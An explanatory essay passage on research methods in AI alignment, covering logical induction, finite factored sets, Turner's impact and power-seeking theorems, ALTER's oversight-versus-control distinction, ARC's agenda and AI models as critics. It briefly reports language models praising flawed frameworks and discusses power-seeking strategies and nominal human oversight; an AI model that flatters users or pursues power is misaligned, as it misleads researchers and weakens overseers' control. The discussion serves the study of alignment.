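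In 2014 Garrabrant set a concrete target, the Benford test. In many fast-growing sequences, about 30% of the numbers start with the digit 1. For example, three of the first ten powers of 2 do (1, 16 and 128). The Ackermann numbers soon become too large for any computer to work out their first digits, so a sensible reasoner should give each of those a probability of log₁₀ 2, or about 30%, of starting with 1. More generally, an algorithm passes the test if it finds the right frequency in any series of claims that no sufficiently fast algorithm can distinguish from a random one.

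Garrabrant's group failed to pass the Benford test for about six months. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, but it was "really hacky and ugly", and its probability for a single claim didn't obviously settle over time. Demski's method did settle on consistent probabilities in the long run, but it wasn't designed for the Benford test. The next goal was a single algorithm that would pass the test and settle on consistent probabilities, partly in the hope that requiring both would rule out hacky solutions. Garrabrant also made the test harder, so that the existing algorithm failed it.

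In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant noticed that both requirements were special cases of one condition: no gambler with limited starting money can win an unlimited amount by betting against the probabilities. One kind of gambler could exploit an algorithm that fails the Benford test, and another could exploit one whose probabilities stay inconsistent. Garrabrant and a colleague worked out how to meet the condition that same day. Their first algorithm already had nearly all the properties in the final paper, and they spent most of the next six months tidying the theory.

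The dates show that a counterexample, a concrete test and two partial solutions came before the walk, though a shorter account would probably leave them out. This sequence fits Wentworth's advice to formalize a concept for separate uses and then look for a definition that covers them all.

The history has less detail about where the gambler came from. One reader asked how much the idea owed to Dutch book theorems, older results showing that a person with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Another reader guessed that the theorems were between very and crucially important. If that is right, logical induction may be an example of what Shimi calls a translation, and Shimi had not found any translations in AI alignment.

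### Going down one more step

Garrabrant's later work on finite factored sets started from dissatisfaction with an earlier theory. According to MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), he wanted to save the concept of time from the strange causal loops in decision theory. Such a loop seems to arise when an employer decides today whether to hire someone by predicting what that person will do next year.

In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview, Garrabrant explains what was wrong with the earlier theory, called Cartesian frames. It describes the world as a function:

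agent's choice × environment's choice → state of the world

If a mouse can go left or right and the cheese can be on the left or right, the function gives the outcome for each of the four combinations. But anyone who lists the combinations this way has assumed that the mouse's choice can change without the cheese moving. Garrabrant wanted to derive this independence from something more basic, and his attempt developed into the new theory.

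Garrabrant describes the technique as going down one more step when the pieces don't fit together. It is worth doing when a concept is both important and full of inconsistencies, and it doesn't require going all the way down to the atoms. The technique resembles asking what must be true of a system for a word to apply, but Garrabrant asks this about the mathematics.

Philosophers call something "grue" if it is green until a certain date and blue afterward, and it is hard to say why "blue" is a better concept. Garrabrant thinks factored sets show, in principle, how to tell such concepts apart using only raw data. This might help researchers who study neural networks, because individual neurons could be as artificial as "grue". Garrabrant wasn't looking for this application, and gives it as a reason to work very abstractly. It is some evidence against Shimi's advice to choose an application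 first, but in 2021 the application was still only hoped for.

Garrabrant also keeps using ideas that are wrong in many ways as long as they lead to good new ones. If correcting such an idea makes it less fruitful, Garrabrant undoes the correction.

It is less clear how useful other people found factored sets. In *Finite Factored Sets LW transcript with running commentary*, Daniel Filan asked whether the theory had pictures, since he liked being able to look at causal diagrams. Garrabrant said on AXRP that causal diagrams were still easier to picture, and that this was a bad sign, though not a strong one because the theory was so new.

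### Turner's changing verdict

Alex Turner's work on impact began with an informal question about what makes an action a big deal. Earlier researchers had measured how much an action changes the world. Turner noticed that a bomb matters because it ruins people's lives, and that nobody would care if it went off in an empty desert. On this view, an action has a large impact if it changes someone's ability to get what they want.

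The resulting method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an AI for changing its own ability to achieve a range of randomly generated goals. Suppose there are two such goals, both achievable, and the AI pushes a crate into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. If this makes one goal impossible and doesn't affect the other, the AI's ability changes by 1 for the first goal and 0 for the second, an average of 0.5. The penalty grows with this average. The method worked in tiny grid worlds, and in 2020 Turner reported that it also worked in a much larger and more chaotic game.

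Turner's first attempt was flawed. Turner remembers then staring at a blank whiteboard until the equation came. In notes on method from that period, however, Turner put informal thinking first, warning that formalizing too early produces useless mathematics. Turner recommended breaking each solution and working out why it broke, and also using concrete examples. Thinking about a robot that might knock over vases helped Turner get started, though the example turned out to be misleading.

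Turner's work on power began in 2019 with the conviction that it should be possible to prove that certain strategies, such as staying alive, help with almost any goal. Turner expected to identify these strategies easily in a tiny model of decision-making. Doing so took two years, and the resulting thesis contains 281 theorems.

Turner's opinion of both projects has since changed. After finishing the PhD in 2022, Turner was proud of having explained a mystery but regretted not stopping much earlier. Proving theorems had felt good, and the problems had clear boundaries. Filan had suggested forming a picture of the whole alignment problem, but Turner had avoided this because it was uncomfortable. By October 2024, Turner sometimes fantasized about retracting the paper on optimal policies because it might mislead people about trained systems. Turner wrote that the work on impact had not yet mattered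 for advanced AI.

A reader of the 2022 account disagreed about power. The reader had often shown the paper to machine learning researchers, who took a formal paper more seriously than an informal essay. Turner proposed a harder standard, which was whether anyone could imagine looking back and saying that alignment might not have been solved without this work, and the reader could imagine that. Thorstad (2024) is more critical, arguing in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges.

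A more recent paper from ALTER (2026), an Israeli research organization, also reports a benefit in discussion, in this case from distinguishing between overseeing an AI system and controlling it. Suppose an employee approves 1,000 of a system's actions a day by clicking a button. A company might call this human oversight, although nobody could properly consider so many actions. According to ALTER, the distinction gives people who work on standards and policy a clearer way to separate such cases from real oversight. That is a sensible use for a definition, but the benefit is hard to measure, and the account comes from the organization that drew the distinction.

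Turner moved to experiments at the end of 2022. In January 2023, Turner changed some of the internal numbers of a small network that guided a simulated mouse through a maze, and the mouse ignored the cheese. After the technique had worked in only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60% chance that it would be a big deal for language models. Dozens of papers followed up on it, although an attempt to use it to raise the benchmark scores of Google's Gemini failed. The technique controls networks, so its success doesn't show that Turner's conceptual methods work. But the written forecast makes this account more reliable than one based on memory.

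### Advice that conflicts

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen recommends doing five or ten times as much Builder/Breaker as one otherwise would. A newcomer should break five complete proposals for safe and useful AI, do something else for a while, then invent one or two more and break those too. The proposals should be complete because someone who studies only one component may not notice that the difficulty has moved to another. For example, a plan to "have the AI ask a trusted overseer" can look fine if nobody considers how to build the overseer.

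Benson-Tilsen suggests that when a proposal fails, the researcher draw a much broader conclusion than the failure justifies, of the form "no proposal can work unless it does X". The researcher then looks for a proposal that works without X. This reverses the usual process, because the proposal is now the counterexample to the broad conclusion.

Benson-Tilsen and Xu both want researchers to attack many proposals, but they disagree about what to do between attacks. Xu advises going to great lengths, though not any length, to avoid anything that "smells like philosophy". Benson-Tilsen wants people to stay with fundamental questions for as long as it takes, and thinks that those who discuss only neat mathematical or empirical matters are choosing questions that are easy to study over ones that matter. They disagree partly because their aims differ. Xu was designing an algorithm for a problem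 that the team had already stated, while Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone has stated the important problems well.

Benson-Tilsen also doesn't think that most mathematical work on agency will pay off soon. In the comments on *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, Benson-Tilsen compares alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In that comparison, most of this work resembles mathematicians amusing themselves, which would eventually lead to calculus but take a very long time. A reader suggested a debate with someone who thinks more highly of such research. Benson-Tilsen welcomed the idea but wasn't sure there was a real disagreement.

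Some conflicting advice may suit different people. Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* describes researchers who never turn their abstract ideas into anything definite and so miss most of the benefit. Others formalize too soon and end up with ad-hoc definitions. "Formalize sooner" would help the first group and harm the second. An account that recommends formalizing earlier or waiting longer is therefore hard to use unless it also describes the person who followed that advice.

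### Christiano's forecast

Christiano's 2021 forecast is useful because he published it before he knew the outcome. He gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. In *My research methodology*, he says the estimate comes largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that the project had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier. Another was that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't.

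Some readers thought his language was too optimistic. One reader pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, but engineers can still build bridges that stand. Another replied that this comparison works only if somebody can sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall, and that nobody can yet do this for AI. Christiano preferred a comparison with insecure software. Insecure software is common, but when a program lets an attacker take over a computer, somebody has usually made an avoidable mistake.

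After the contest on eliciting latent knowledge, his organization, the Alignment Research Center, moved toward more mathematical questions. At one stage it described its work as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its outputs, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification. It has since worked on estimating a network's average output from its structure. The obvious alternative is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs.

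If a program adds up 20 random bits, the average of 100 runs will typically be off by about 0.2, but someone who reads the program can work out that the true average is exactly 10. Neural networks are much harder to read. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on some mathematical problems of this kind, and one of its researchers wrote that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022. ARC says that its agenda has developed considerably over about 15 months, and credits ideas such as one it calls the Matching Sampling Principle.

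The center still uses the older technique of looking for counterexamples. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes trainee projects that include finding them for proposed algorithms. People can agree more easily on a counterexample to an estimation method than on a failure story, because anyone can compare the estimate with the true average.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano announces that he is executive director again and calls the agenda "an ambitious bet". He plans to look for explanations of how networks behave, then use them to detect and correct misalignment. Calling this a bet suggests that ARC hasn't reached the first outcome he would accept, a strategy for which he can find no failure story. ARC hasn't reached the second either, a general account of why alignment could be impossible.

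The forecast had no deadline, so it hasn't failed. Christiano also expected that people would need to spend years looking for a flaw in even a good strategy without finding one. But five years without either outcome is a reason to lower the estimate somewhat, and the change of agenda suggests that the original proposals were further from working than he had hoped.

### Which steps AI systems can take over

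By late 2026, AI systems had solved well-known open problems in mathematics and could turn long human proofs into code that a computer can check. How much these abilities help clarify a concept depends on how far it has already been clarified.

| Step | What an AI system can do | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Search for a proof of a stated theorem | Whether the theorem is about the intended concept |
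| Checking a proof | Translate it into code and find gaps | Whether the code states the same theorem |
| Finding counterexamples | Search many small cases of a formal claim | Whether an informal case really counts |
| Criticizing a concept | Suggest ambiguities and missing conditions | Whether it has overlooked something important |

A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step in Wentworth and Lorell's attempted proof of a theorem about resampling, and an automated search might have found the counterexample sooner. But neither tool would have identified which measure of error to use instead.

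In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why the last row of the table is the hardest. People can evaluate some research with a single number, such as how well a model predicts text, most science with experiments, and mathematics with proofs. None of these methods works for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, so people have to evaluate it by thinking and arguing, without ever seeing the answer.

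Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it rather than by the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because it made testable predictions. By the same standard, logical induction became easier to evaluate once Garrabrant had the Benford test, though choosing that test still took judgment.

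People have a poor record of settling questions in this category, as the persistent disagreements in philosophy show. One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought experiments matter partly because they help people with good judgment persuade others. Geologists who saw early that continents move could keep gathering evidence until the others were persuaded. The reader thought bad ideas survive in philosophy because a philosopher with equally good judgment has no such evidence to show.

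Another reader reported that language models used as critics would praise a framework without mentioning a basic confusion in it. A person can usually check a claim that something is missing, but general praise gives them nothing specific to check. Christiano's method has the same asymmetry between rejecting a proposal and approving it.

The complaint concerns older models. Better training may reduce the flattery, but it wouldn't remove the asymmetry, because even an honest critic can overlook something. Another participant in the discussion proposed more modest requirements. For example, a model should mention the problems it knows about, or it shouldn't be much worse than human researchers at finding important ones. In 2025, Carlsmith already found models helpful partners for philosophical thinking and thought they did better than most smart undergraduates.

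Carlsmith also suggests an experiment that could measure how useful AI models are as critics. Researchers would put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't detect them, and see whether those people do better with AI help. New definitions of "goal" or "knowledge" would suit this well. Old ones wouldn't work, because a model may have read the published counterexamples to them. The experimenters should also include sound definitions, because a critic that objects to everything would find every planted mistake.

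### How reliable the accounts are

The accounts connect techniques with products as follows:

| Technique | Reported product | Reporter | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete test, then one condition covering two partial solutions | Logical induction | Garrabrant | Demski built on it, while Garrabrant went back to question its treatment of time |
| Going down one step when concepts don't fit | Finite factored sets | Garrabrant | In 2021 Garrabrant still found causal diagrams easier to picture |
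| Fully specified toy world | Game of Life case for honest answers | Xu | It clarified the aim, and the center later turned to estimation |
| Informal question before the formula | Attainable utility preservation | Turner | It worked in games, but Turner says it hasn't yet mattered for advanced AI |
| Proof, starting from a tiny model | Theorems about power | Turner | Turner has considered retracting one paper, and Thorstad disputes what such theorems show |
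| Drawing a distinction | Oversight versus control | ALTER | ALTER reported in 2026 that it remained useful in policy discussions |
| Proposals and failure stories | Objections to several training methods | Christiano | Neither of his two hoped-for outcomes has arrived |

In every row, the person reporting the result did the work or belonged to the group that did. These reporters know details that nobody else could supply, but they also decide what to include. Garrabrant wrote the history of logical induction because several people had asked how it happened. People seldom ask this about a failed idea, and the abandoned 2013 proposal is on record mainly because a success followed it. A technique that usually fails could still look good if only the people who succeeded with it wrote about it.

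Researchers' views of their own techniques also change over time. In 2021, Turner's theorems would have counted as a clear success for starting from a tiny model and proving what follows, but Turner now values them less. Turner has also added a notice to the old notes on method that they have not described how Turner works since 2024. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the advice comes without evidence and that it is unknown whether attempts to mentor others succeeded.

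Nobody seems to have compared the techniques directly. The successes in the table can't replace a comparison, because they involved different people, problems and amounts of time. Garrabrant had help from several strong mathematicians and worked on the problem for years, so it is impossible to tell from this one case whether the same people would have succeeded without the Benford test.

A group that planned to study how alignment researchers work discussed ways to find out which techniques produce results. One reader suggested looking for researchers who don't use a common technique and asking how they get the same benefits. The reader also suggested trying new methods on newcomers first, since a method that turned out badly would do less harm. The planners preferred case studies from the history of science, because historians already know which methods succeeded. They also thought they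 could more easily tell whether they were helping established researchers, because they could compare new work with earlier work.

Researchers could test some of the techniques in a small trial. They could give newcomers the same flawed definition, ask half to build a toy world and half to attempt a proof, and count how many in each group find the flaw within a week. This would measure how well each technique exposes a known error, but it would provide little evidence about how well each helps people invent something like the gambler condition, which took Garrabrant more than two years to find.
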